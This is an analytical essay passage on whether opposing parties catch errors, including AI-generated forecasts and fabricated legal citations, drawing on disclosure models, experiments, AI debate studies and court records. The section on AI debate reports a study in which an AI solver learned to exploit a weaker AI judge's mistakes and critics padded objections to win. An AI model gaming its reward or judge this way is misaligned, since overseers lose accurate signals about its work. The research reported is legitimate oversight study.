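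A side can also organise itself, for instance by appointing one delegation to check for all five, so that it acts as a single party and checking becomes certain again. Robert Dahl, a political scientist, is associated with the view that competing interest groups keep each other in balance, while Olson doubted that the groups would form. In *When Olson Meets Dahl*, Martimort combines these views by modelling conflicting groups that form inefficiently and produce inefficient policy. A lawsuit with one party and one lawyer on each side avoids the problem of organising a group, which makes it the most favourable setting for opponents to check each other.

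Even when two opponents rely on the same AI, a more accurate AI can let more errors through. Each opponent checks only while half the error rate, multiplied by 100 million, exceeds 2 million, which means while the error rate is above 4 percent. If the rate falls from 5 percent to 3, both stop checking. No errors got through before, but now 3 percent of forecasts contain an error that nobody checks for. At that error rate, two states with a common interest would let through only about 1.3 percent, because each worries about errors in both directions. If the stakes doubled, the opponents would keep checking until the error rate fell below 2 percent.

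### Errors that opponents have no reason to find

The condition that some party wants the truth known fails for several kinds of error, however fierce the contest.

Some errors suit every side. Suppose an inflated forecast lets the mediator offer each delegation more water than it expected. The shortfall will appear in the second decade of the treaty, when other governments are in office. All ten delegations would rather announce a success than reopen the talks, so even one that has privately checked the forecast and found the error may be reluctant to report it.

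Other errors hurt only people who are not represented in the negotiations. The forecast might state that the wetlands at the river's mouth need 5 percent of the flow when they need 15. The correct figure would leave less water for both the upstream and downstream states, and the fishing communities that depend on the wetlands belong to a country that is not negotiating. Court judgments can also affect people who were never parties to the case.

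Opponents also ignore points that neither of them needs. For example, an annex to the forecast may contain a table of sediment loads that no clause of the treaty uses. A mistake in the table wouldn't affect the treaty, but an engineer designing a dam ten years later may trust it because ten governments signed the document. The more contested the document was, the more likely the engineer may be to assume that somebody checked every page.

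A side may know of an error that hurts it and still say nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when parties disclose in turn, each may keep quiet about something it would like known, for fear that disclosing it will lead others to reveal more. The downstream states may know that the runoff figure is too high but suspect that an inspection would also find an error in the rainfall figure, which favours them. If the upstream states are in a similar position, both errors stay in the forecast.

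Finally, an error may harm each party too little to make checking worthwhile. If a mistake would cost each of a thousand farmers a few thousand dollars, none of them will hire a hydrologist to look for it.

Fabricated citations don't fit neatly into any of these groups. A state cares about the runoff figure, not the survey cited for it. If the survey doesn't exist but the figure is roughly right, correcting the reference doesn't change how much water any state gets. But a state that dislikes the forecast for other reasons can use the fabrication to discredit the whole document, so even a fabrication that doesn't affect the figures may be worth finding. States may therefore check references more because they want to embarrass an opponent than because they care about any particular figure.

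### When an opponent makes the other side do less

The calculation for the river assumed that one side's checking has no effect on the other's. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, find that it can discourage the other side from checking. In their model, each expert first decides how much to spend on gathering evidence, then shows or conceals it. Each wants to move the decision maker's belief in one direction, and gains in proportion to how far it moves.

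An expert benefits from searching for evidence only when the search turns up something favourable. An expert who skips the search has nothing to show, so the decision maker suspects that the expert is hiding bad news and becomes sceptical. If favourable evidence could have been found, the decision maker is too sceptical, and the other expert's report or silence will on average correct part of the mistake. Skipping the search therefore hurts an expert less when another expert is present, even an opposed one. This makes evidence gathering a strategic substitute, as it was among parties with common interests, and the decision maker may do better to consult just one biased expert.

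*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about evidence that the parties already hold. It adds a disclosure cost, such as lawyers' fees for preparing documents or the loss of a trade secret. In one example, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each party has an 80 percent chance of holding evidence about it. That evidence is conclusive 30 percent of the time. Otherwise it points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. Presenting it costs 0.36, on a scale where moving the decision maker from certainty that the claim is false to certainty that it is true is worth 1.

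A party that wants the claim believed may have favourable but inconclusive evidence. If it is the only party and stays silent, the decision maker puts the probability that the claim is true at about 0.31. Showing the evidence raises that to 0.70, and the gain of 0.39 makes showing it worthwhile.

Suppose the first party now has an opponent who would produce conclusive evidence against the claim if it had any. The first party thinks the claim is probably true, so it expects the opponent to have no such evidence. The opponent's silence will then raise the decision maker's belief without any effort by the first party. Allowing for the small chance that the opponent does speak, the first party expects the belief to be about 0.341 if it stays silent itself. Showing its evidence now gains slightly less than 0.36, so the first party withholds it. The opponent reasons the same way about its own inconclusive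 evidence, so the decision maker hears only conclusive evidence from either side.

The paper scores the decision maker by squared error, with 0 for a perfect decision and −0.25 for a decision made with no evidence. The score is −0.1864 with one party and −0.19 with two opposed parties. The loss is small, and the example's numbers were chosen to produce it. In general, adding an opponent when disclosure is costly can either help or hurt the decision maker, but the example disproves the claim that it can only help. A lower disclosure cost is not always better either. If the cost in the example rises from 0.36 to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the decision maker does as well with two opposed parties as with one.

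This effect comes from how the decision maker interprets silence. Kartik and colleagues stress that it is not free-riding, since the two parties want opposite things. It rests on a theorem in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), which shows that when two people disagree, each expects further evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. A party that withholds good news therefore expects the other side's contribution to help its case.

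The result reverses if hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. Kartik and colleagues mention that American regulators fined Honda 70 million dollars in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Someone who risks such a fine must expect silence to make the decision maker more optimistic than the evidence warrants. Other people's evidence will tend to correct that optimism, so a party gains less by concealing evidence the more others disclose. This makes disclosures strategic complements, and an extra party always helps.

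Kartik and colleagues mostly assume that each party has its own independent evidence, but parties who examine the same AI-written forecast are more likely to find the same errors. An appendix to the 2026 paper covers the extreme case, in which every informed party has seen the same evidence. Opposed parties then each disclose less than they would alone, even if disclosure is free. If neither speaks, the decision maker has to allow that either one may be hiding something, so silence hurts each of them less. Parties on the same side disclose more. A plain fabrication should come out in any case, because a party still discloses its most favourable evidence. The downstream states might, however, withhold a finding like the wet-decade survey, which helps their case only a little.

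### Unequal means and false alarms

Opponents seldom have the same resources. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that an adversarial procedure always achieves a given standard of justice at a lower social cost. But the parties' investigative budgets depend mainly on their own wealth, so the standard may be too low and the inequality large. An inquisitorial procedure lets the public authorities set the whole investigative budget.

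Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal inquisitor. In their model, each party produces its most favourable piece of evidence and the court works from the difference between the two, while the inquisitor averages all the evidence. Neither method is always better. Suppose independent estimates of the river's flow typically miss by 10 percent in either direction. If each side commissions the same number of estimates and shows only its favourite, the midpoint is right on average. If the upstream states commission ten and the downstream states can afford only two, the midpoint is about 5 percent too high on average. A mediator who knew how many estimates each side had bought could correct for this, but neither side has to disclose the estimates it discarded.

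The models discussed so far also rule out lying. That assumption is reasonable when the complaint is a missing citation, but less so when a state claims that a runoff figure is unrepresentative, because the state can exaggerate or raise an alarm about a sound forecast. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2021) models two opposed parties who both know the truth and can misstate it, though they lose more the larger the misstatement. Misstatement then occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the decision maker still always makes the right choice, but these depend on implausible beliefs about unexpected reports. In the more plausible ones, both parties tell the truth when the facts are extreme and sometimes misstate them when the decision is close. If two reports recommend different actions, the decision maker can tell that at least one is false but not which. Shin had suspected that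 adversarial procedure is superior only when evidence is verifiable, and Vaccari confirms this by showing that an inquisitorial procedure may do better when it is not.

Courts test doubtful evidence by questioning the people who present it. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, find that cross-examination on its own can make decisions worse, although the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In their illustration, a plaintiff gathers evidence and may hold back the unfavourable part. The defendant's lawyer then questions the plaintiff's witnesses to suggest that something is missing. Hard questioning will expose some plaintiffs who withheld evidence, but it will also make some who withheld nothing look dishonest.

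The cross-examiner wants to win, so they design questions that the plaintiff will fail as often as possible, while making sure each failure still gives the court enough reason to change its mind. When the plaintiff fails, the court is only just willing to find for the defendant, and its new decision is as likely to be wrong as the original one. The overall chance of error stays the same, but some of the errors now favour the defendant instead of the plaintiff. A plaintiff who foresees this has less to gain from gathering evidence and gathers less, so errors increase.

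Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks follow-up questions, repairs much of the damage. It helps honest witnesses more than dishonest ones, so for any given evidence the court makes fewer mistakes than it would with no questioning. But the plaintiff still has less reason to gather evidence than without cross-examination, so the net result depends on whether the gain from questioning outweighs the loss of evidence. Something similar could happen on the river. If the downstream delegations can make any forecast look careless by questioning its author for an afternoon, the upstream states will see little point in paying for a careful check before they present it.

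Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, also study parties who lose something by misstating the truth, but reach a more favourable conclusion about opponents. They compare a single biased source with two sources biased in opposite directions. Both situations allow many equilibria, and either can look better depending on which equilibria are compared, so the paper applies the same selection rule to both. Under that rule, adding an opposed source improves the decision maker's choices if that source loses enough by misstating the facts. As this loss grows, the added source causes fewer mistakes but still restrains the first. If the two sources are mirror images of each other, the decision maker always gains.

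Sanesi and Vaccari add two qualifications. A sceptical enough decision maker can get almost the whole truth from one source, much as Milgrom and Roberts's mediator could. And decisions that are better for the decision maker aren't always better overall, because the sources' payoffs count too, and a misleading source sometimes produces the highest total payoff.

For AI output, this condition favours opponents most where errors are easiest to confirm. A state that falsely accuses the forecast of citing a nonexistent survey will soon be found out, so such accusations are credible. Exaggerating is much less risky when the complaint is that a real survey is unrepresentative, so the other delegations will discount that complaint even when it is correct, which lowers the reward for checking the survey.

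## Does having an opponent improve accuracy when it is tested?

In these models, each party knows what a check is worth and pays for one whenever it is worth the price. *Information gatekeepers* (2011) reports a laboratory test of that assumption. Two adversaries want a decision maker to reach opposite conclusions about an unknown fact. Each can buy evidence, which becomes public immediately, so neither can hide a disappointing result. An adversary whom the evidence already favours has little reason to buy more, while the other can buy another piece in the hope that it supports their side.

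Theory predicts that if evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary will buy less and the rival will buy more. The rival probably buys more because a favourable finding is worth more when the other side can't afford to answer it. The participants behaved as predicted, but departed from the theoretical optimum in 15 percent of their choices. When they should have stopped, they bought more evidence 39 percent of the time, and when they should have bought, they stopped 8 percent of the time. Forty rounds of practice made little difference.

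People with something to win therefore do buy evidence, if anything too often, which is encouraging for opponent checking. But the result on costs also means that a well-equipped side searches more when its opponent is poor. This did limited harm in the experiment because everything either side bought became public, whereas rich upstream states could choose to publish only the findings they liked. Buying evidence in a laboratory is also quick, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a delegation would spend three weeks rerunning a river forecast.

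Experiments on court procedure have mostly ignored the cost of searching for information. When Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) compared adversarial and inquisitorial systems in the laboratory, they knew of only four earlier attempts, including Block, Parker and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Those four studied how well each system brings out relevant information and reaches accurate decisions. They took the disputes as given and did not compare trial costs, so they do not show whether a party would think the search worth paying for.

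### Opponents who already know the answer

An opponent who finds an error still has to convince the decision maker that it is one. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) studied this step using maths questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers. They won 50 cents if they were right, lost 50 cents if they were wrong and got nothing for a blank, so random guessing earned nothing on average.

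Before each question, the experimenter showed the correct answer to two other participants, who acted as experts and each recommended an answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every wrong answer. Both were free to lie. The participants knew that the experts had opposite interests but not which expert was on their side.

Participants with lower SAT maths scores earned about 9 cents a question on their own and 7 cents after hearing the two experts. Those with higher scores earned 16 cents on their own and 19 after hearing them. Contradictory recommendations are of little use to someone who can't already tell which is right. The experts helped on hard questions, where average earnings rose from 2 cents to 13. That may be why *Nothing But the Truth*, the 2008 article that first described these experiments, reported that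 competition improved decisions overall.

Small changes to the rules helped the weaker participants much more. They earned 28 cents a question when an expert was fined $1 for a false recommendation, and 35 cents when the fine was $15. The result for the $1 fine is more surprising, because with the usual 11 participants an expert could gain up to $5.50 by misleading the weaker ones. In another version, the experimenter rolled a die and, half the time, replaced any false recommendation with the correct answer before reading it out. The weaker participants then earned 32 cents a question, partly because the experimenter had replaced some of the lies.

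Letting the experts exchange reasons raised the weaker participants' earnings to 27 cents. Across all participants, though, the exchange helped only with easy questions. On hard ones, average earnings were 12 cents, no better than when the experts simply named an answer. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments were too hard to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. The other results for hard questions are erratic. With a 50% chance of verification, participants lost 9 cents a question when there was no fine for lying, earned 43 cents with a one-dollar fine, and earned only 14 cents with a two-dollar fine. A larger fine shouldn't make experts less honest, so these figures are probably noisy.

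In the river example, the nonexistent glacier survey is like an easy question. The survey from an unusually wet decade is more like a hard one, because delegations without a hydrologist may hear both arguments and still not know which is right.

Research on juries has found a similar problem. Courts often assume that if one side's expert presents flawed research, the other side will expose it. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, summarises several studies of that assumption. Opposing experts identified the flaws when asked to testify, but their testimony seemed to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, without making them better at telling good methods from bad. Jurors apparently took the disagreement to mean that the experts would say whatever they were paid to say, or that scientists had reached no consensus. Cross-examination did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to the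 flaws either.

### AI systems that argue opposite answers

AI researchers have run many of the recent experiments on whether an opponent improves accuracy, because they want to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two such systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, which may be a person or another AI. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

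*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early success. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Human judges answered 60 percent of the questions correctly without help, 78 percent with a single adviser and 88 percent after a debate. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

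Part of that gain came from the debaters' access to the story. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer on every task. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results on the other tasks were mixed. The ten states can all read the forecast, so an opponent helps by noticing something the others have overlooked, which is harder than quoting a page they haven't seen.

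In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate in conditions closer to a real dispute. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. The AI debaters had reference material and cited it, and the judges could question them between rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent over 448 debates, but fell from 61 to 60 percent over 448 sessions with a single adviser.

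A lone adviser is most clearly a danger when the judge starts out right and the adviser argues for the wrong answer. In the 140 sessions of this kind, only 49 percent of judges kept the correct answer. Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with one adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was about 5 points and could have been chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who had even less information. The study covered unfamiliar technologies and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words, with no verified quotations. Across five experiments with 507 people, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among judges in the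 basic debate and fell from 51 to 49 percent among those who heard a single adviser. Because the debate group started ten points lower, comparing the gains overstates the benefit of debate, but that group still finished nine points ahead.

| Study | Human judges' information | Without help | Single adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a text they could not read | 60% | 78% | 88% |
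| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments with citations, and answers to their own questions | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Short arguments only | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Across the three studies, judges were less accurate after a debate when they had less information. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies used different questions, AI systems and kinds of people. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50 percent, and the judges in the last row did only a little better.

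Carro and colleagues also tried combining several people's opinions, which is closer to what a committee does. When people heard a debate and then voted independently, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. In a separate condition, people discussed the question after the debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 63 percent. Discussion may therefore add little once a committee has heard both sides.

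Debate was less reliable when the judge was an AI. In the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that could have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. The researchers also tested three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 together, after giving some of them false beliefs that put their starting accuracy at 49 percent. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell to 44 percent. Judges in the minority were far more likely to change their answer than judges in the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

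### When the judge stops checking

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined how AI judges used an opponent's objections. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the problem and the solution throughout, so it could have worked through them itself.

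In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points over a setup in which only the proposer argued. It made no measurable difference in the other two. The scores measured how well judges recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the objections for itself. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts from one unsuccessful pairing and found that the judge had worked through the solution in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise each side's claims instead.

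An AI judge gains nothing by saving effort, so this isn't free-riding in the economist's sense, but the outcome is similar. A second reader took over some of the first reader's checking but was no better at it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. The practical lesson is that an opponent helps most when it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge still examines what it is told. A single objection from the critic achieved about as much as a full exchange of rebuttals, which suggests that delegations could save time by circulating a written list of suspected errors.

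Google DeepMind researchers trained an AI to solve maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). With no opponent, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then added a critic that earned more reward the less often the judge accepted the solver's answer. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. A solver trained with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

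This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. Similar tricks also work on people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that techniques such as jargon, padding and faulty logic shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by about 9 percentage points towards the side that used them.

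None of these experiments measures whether an opponent would bother to check. The researchers choose the questions, pay for the computing and instruct the AI systems to argue, usually for an assigned side. Elasky and colleagues let critics agree with the solution, but even those critics could not save effort by staying silent. The experiments therefore test persuasion, or how well a judge can use objections once somebody has raised them. In the river treaty example, this is like assuming that the downstream states have already hired a hydrologist. A judge's 88 percent accuracy after a debate would not help the negotiators if nobody had read the forecast.

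### Proceedings with only one side

Real court proceedings offer some evidence of what happens without an opponent. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the FBI ask a special American court for permission to wiretap or search suspected agents of foreign powers. Only the government appears before the court, and the targets generally get no chance to challenge the order later. The judges therefore depend on the FBI to get its facts right.

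The FBI adopted internal rules for checking its applications in 2001, in response to the court's concerns about errors in 75 of them. Under these rules, known as the Woods Procedures, an agent must keep a file with evidence for every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor must review the file and sign a form. In 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications*.

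The Justice Department's Inspector General (DOJ OIG) then examined 29 other applications to learn whether the problem was widespread. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the FBI could not find the original file for four of them. Each of the other 25 contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts. The department later notified the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of the errors material. In another 209 places, the file lacked required evidence that the FBI later found elsewhere. In a wider inventory of more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 had a missing or incomplete file.

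Justice Department officials told the court that many of the errors were typos or similarly small mistakes. The department had an interest in saying so, and it had decided which errors in the larger sample were material. The Inspector General had decided which errors in the Page case were significant. The 17 significant errors in that case and the four material ones in the larger sample are therefore not comparable.

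The audit shows that an outsider with access to the files could find errors that the agents, their supervisors and several layers of government lawyers had let through, but it can't show that the lack of an opponent caused those errors. Ordinary criminal search warrants would be a useful comparison, because judges also grant them with only the government present, but a defendant may be able to challenge them afterwards. DOJ OIG points out that difference but did not audit a matching sample of warrants, so we can't tell whether agents make fewer mistakes when they expect a defence lawyer to read their work.

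In debt collection, the opponent usually has the right to appear but doesn't use it. The Pew Charitable Trusts, in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), found that in the American jurisdictions with data, more than 70 percent of debt lawsuits ended in a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant didn't respond. Fewer than 10 percent of defendants had a lawyer, while nearly all plaintiffs did. Every defendant stood to lose money if the claim was wrong, so opposed interests alone don't guarantee that anyone will check. The figures don't measure how many of the claims were wrong. Comparing default judgments with contested cases wouldn't settle that, because people with a good defence are probably more likely to respond.

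Defendants in serious criminal trials have lawyers and a great deal at stake. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA testing later cleared. Forensic analysts had testified in all of these trials. In 82 trials (60 percent), prosecution analysts drew conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind them. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about the invalid testimony or brought in their own experts. When they did challenge the testimony, judges seldom granted relief.

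These lawyers had a strong reason to find the errors, which suggests that they lacked the money or scientific training to do so. But the sample contains only trials that ended in the conviction of an innocent person, so it leaves out any case in which a defence lawyer exposed bad forensic evidence and won an acquittal. The 60 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often forensic testimony is invalid, and the study can't show how often defence lawyers catch such errors in trials generally.

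## How often do opposing lawyers catch fabricated citations?

Recognising that a case does not exist takes no scientific training, whereas a defence lawyer may need it to see that a forensic analyst has overstated a result. Fabricated citations are therefore a fairer test of how well opponents check each other. Many civil lawsuits have one party and one lawyer on each side, and in theory every error should come out in that setting. Each client pays a lawyer to attack the other side's argument, and an argument that rests on an invented case is easy to attack. A judge then reads both briefs and may publish a decision, which leaves some record of what each side noticed.

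Checking a citation also takes fairly little effort. Lawyers can look it up in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American case law, or use the free tools that Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that a nonexistent case takes longer to look up than a real one. Someone who finds nothing still has to rule out a typing error or a gap in the database, but even that takes only minutes or hours.

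### Counting the errors that somebody caught

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, started a database in April 2025 of court decisions worldwide in which a party relied on material made up by AI, usually citations. He started it because he could find little data on such cases. The database listed 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An analysis by the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026.

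The number of cases now seems to have stopped growing. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November, though late additions may raise the last figure. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The models of opposed parties suggest that lawyers may also look for fakes less when they expect fewer of them, which would lower the count too. Charlotin's explanation is more likely, though, because judges spent much of 2026 urging lawyers to look harder.

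Charlotin does not think the total is large. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), an Australian review of 520 court cases involving AI, cites an estimate that American state courts alone handle 66 million cases a year. But a low count is reassuring only if most fabricated citations are discovered.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. According to the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, collections of this kind miss errors that nobody notices and those that an opponent or court official raises early enough for the parties to settle the problem before the hearing. They also miss cases where the court doesn't publish its decision, and may miss those where it publishes the decision without mentioning AI. A law librarian writes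 in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Counts of the caught cases also differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

None of these sources counts how often the opponent found the error and how often the judge did. Charlotin's database records the court, the party that used AI, the type of error and the penalty, but not who raised the problem. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, coded 114 American cases by the side and size of the law firm at fault, but did not separate errors that opponents reported from errors that courts found. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed how lawyers in 100 cases behaved once the error was known. Thomson Reuters found 22 cases in about a month in which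 "courts or opposing parties" had discovered fakes, but did not report how many each had discovered.

People who follow these cases have the impression that opponents find most fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing counsel often point them out and that judges sometimes do. In Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, Peter Henderson, one of the three researchers behind *Who Checks the Citations?*, says he thinks few go overlooked, because the adversarial process generally exposes them.

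*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) discusses eight American cases. An opponent raised the errors first in six and the court in two. But Barago, a practising lawyer, picked the cases to show that checking is worthwhile and that failing to check can cost a client money. Articles about lawyers who missed their opponents' fabricated citations naturally contain the reverse proportion, and the true rate is unknown.

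Even a complete count of who found each known fake would not show what share of all fakes opposing lawyers catch. Suppose lawyers file 100 fabricated citations, opponents catch 30, and judges catch a tenth of the remaining 70. Opponents then found 81 percent of the 37 known fakes, but 63 went unnoticed. If opponents instead catch 80 and judges catch half of the remaining 20, opponents found 89 percent of the known fakes, and only 10 went unnoticed. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of briefs and see which of the fakes the other side had reported.

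The same difficulty affects the evidence on who makes the errors. Pfefferkorn found that 56 percent of the faulty filings came from the plaintiff's lawyers and 31 percent from the defendant's, and that 90 percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms acting for plaintiffs may well make more of these errors, but defendants may also catch a larger share of their opponents' errors if they tend to have more money for lawyers.

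In the American entries, self-represented litigants filed most of the faulty material. The other side in those cases may still have had a lawyer who could check the citations. When both sides represent themselves, the judge is likely to be the only lawyer who reads them.

### What an opponent gains by looking

The first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, went much as the theory predicts. In this lawsuit against an airline in a New York federal court, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin records that opposing counsel and the court both challenged them. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and made misleading statements to the court.

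Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the decision as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text to their databases and linked its citations, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image. Until then, a search of either database could have returned the text of the fake opinion.

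The opposing lawyers had to be more persistent in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in the same court. They represented Top Experience, another defendant, and counted 13 fake citations and false quotations from eight real cases in a brief for Affable, according to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association. They sent Affable's lawyer a list of the errors and asked for a correction, and when nothing happened they wrote to the judge. Affable's lawyer responded with more AI-generated filings and, at a hearing, "chose to give many answers, only a few of which were true", in the court's words. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a trial, and gave Top Experience's lawyers permission to seek their fees.

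Large firms can also need opponents to catch their errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, wrote to a New York bankruptcy court to correct errors in an emergency motion. Its opponent, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found them and told the firm. Sullivan & Cromwell said it had comprehensive policies and training on AI, but its staff had not followed them.

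Courts have begun to award money for the work of catching fabricated citations. Barago describes most of the decisions in the table below. Bloomberg Government reports the Illinois award, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports the Alabama award.

| Case | What the opponent did | What the opponent received |
|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. Honl*, Oregon | Identified the errors in an appeal brief | Just over $8,000 |
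| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, Arizona | Found fabrications in several filings and asked for sanctions | Reasonable fees for that work |
| *Support Community v. MPH International*, California | Told the other lawyer about the errors, then opposed withdrawal of the motion | Reasonable fees for part of the work |
| Illinois case | Discovered fake citations in a filing | $59,500 |
| Alabama case | Spent time dealing with the fabrications | More than $55,000 |
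| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, New York | One defendant raised the fakes only after two others had | Nothing for that defendant |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California | Apparently noticed nothing until the court raised it | Nothing |

These fee awards resemble the bounty in Cheredina and Lukyanov's model, but they are a weaker incentive because they mostly repay hours the lawyer has already spent. Suppose that looking up every citation in a brief takes an hour, for which the client pays $400, and that one brief in fifty contains a fabricated case. Clients then spend an average of $20,000 for each fabrication found. If courts refund the $400 only when the search finds a fabrication, clients get back an average of $8 per brief checked. In the model's main example, the sponsor paid nearly three times the cost of a test. Fee awards therefore give lawyers little reason to start looking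 for fabrications, although they give a lawyer who has already found one a good reason to pursue it.

The larger reward is a better chance of winning. If exposing a fake raises that chance by ten percentage points, exposing it is worth $50,000 in a dispute over $500,000. If one brief in fifty contains fakes, each search is worth $1,000 on average, well above its cost. In a dispute over $100,000, a search is worth only $200, and the client does better to skip it. Exposure can weaken an opponent, as in *Support Community*, where the judge let the defendant refile its motion without the invented cases but not put any new authority or argument in their place.

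A lawyer who suspects that the other side has filed an unedited ChatGPT draft should look up every citation, even in a small case. Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default free model to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The best version, from mid-2024, invented the case or gave the wrong case name in 1.23 percent of its case citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so in 6.57 percent. If these errors occur independently, a brief with twenty case citations taken straight from the mid-2024 version has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one, and a brief from GPT-5.1 has a 74 percent chance.

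### Why opponents miss them

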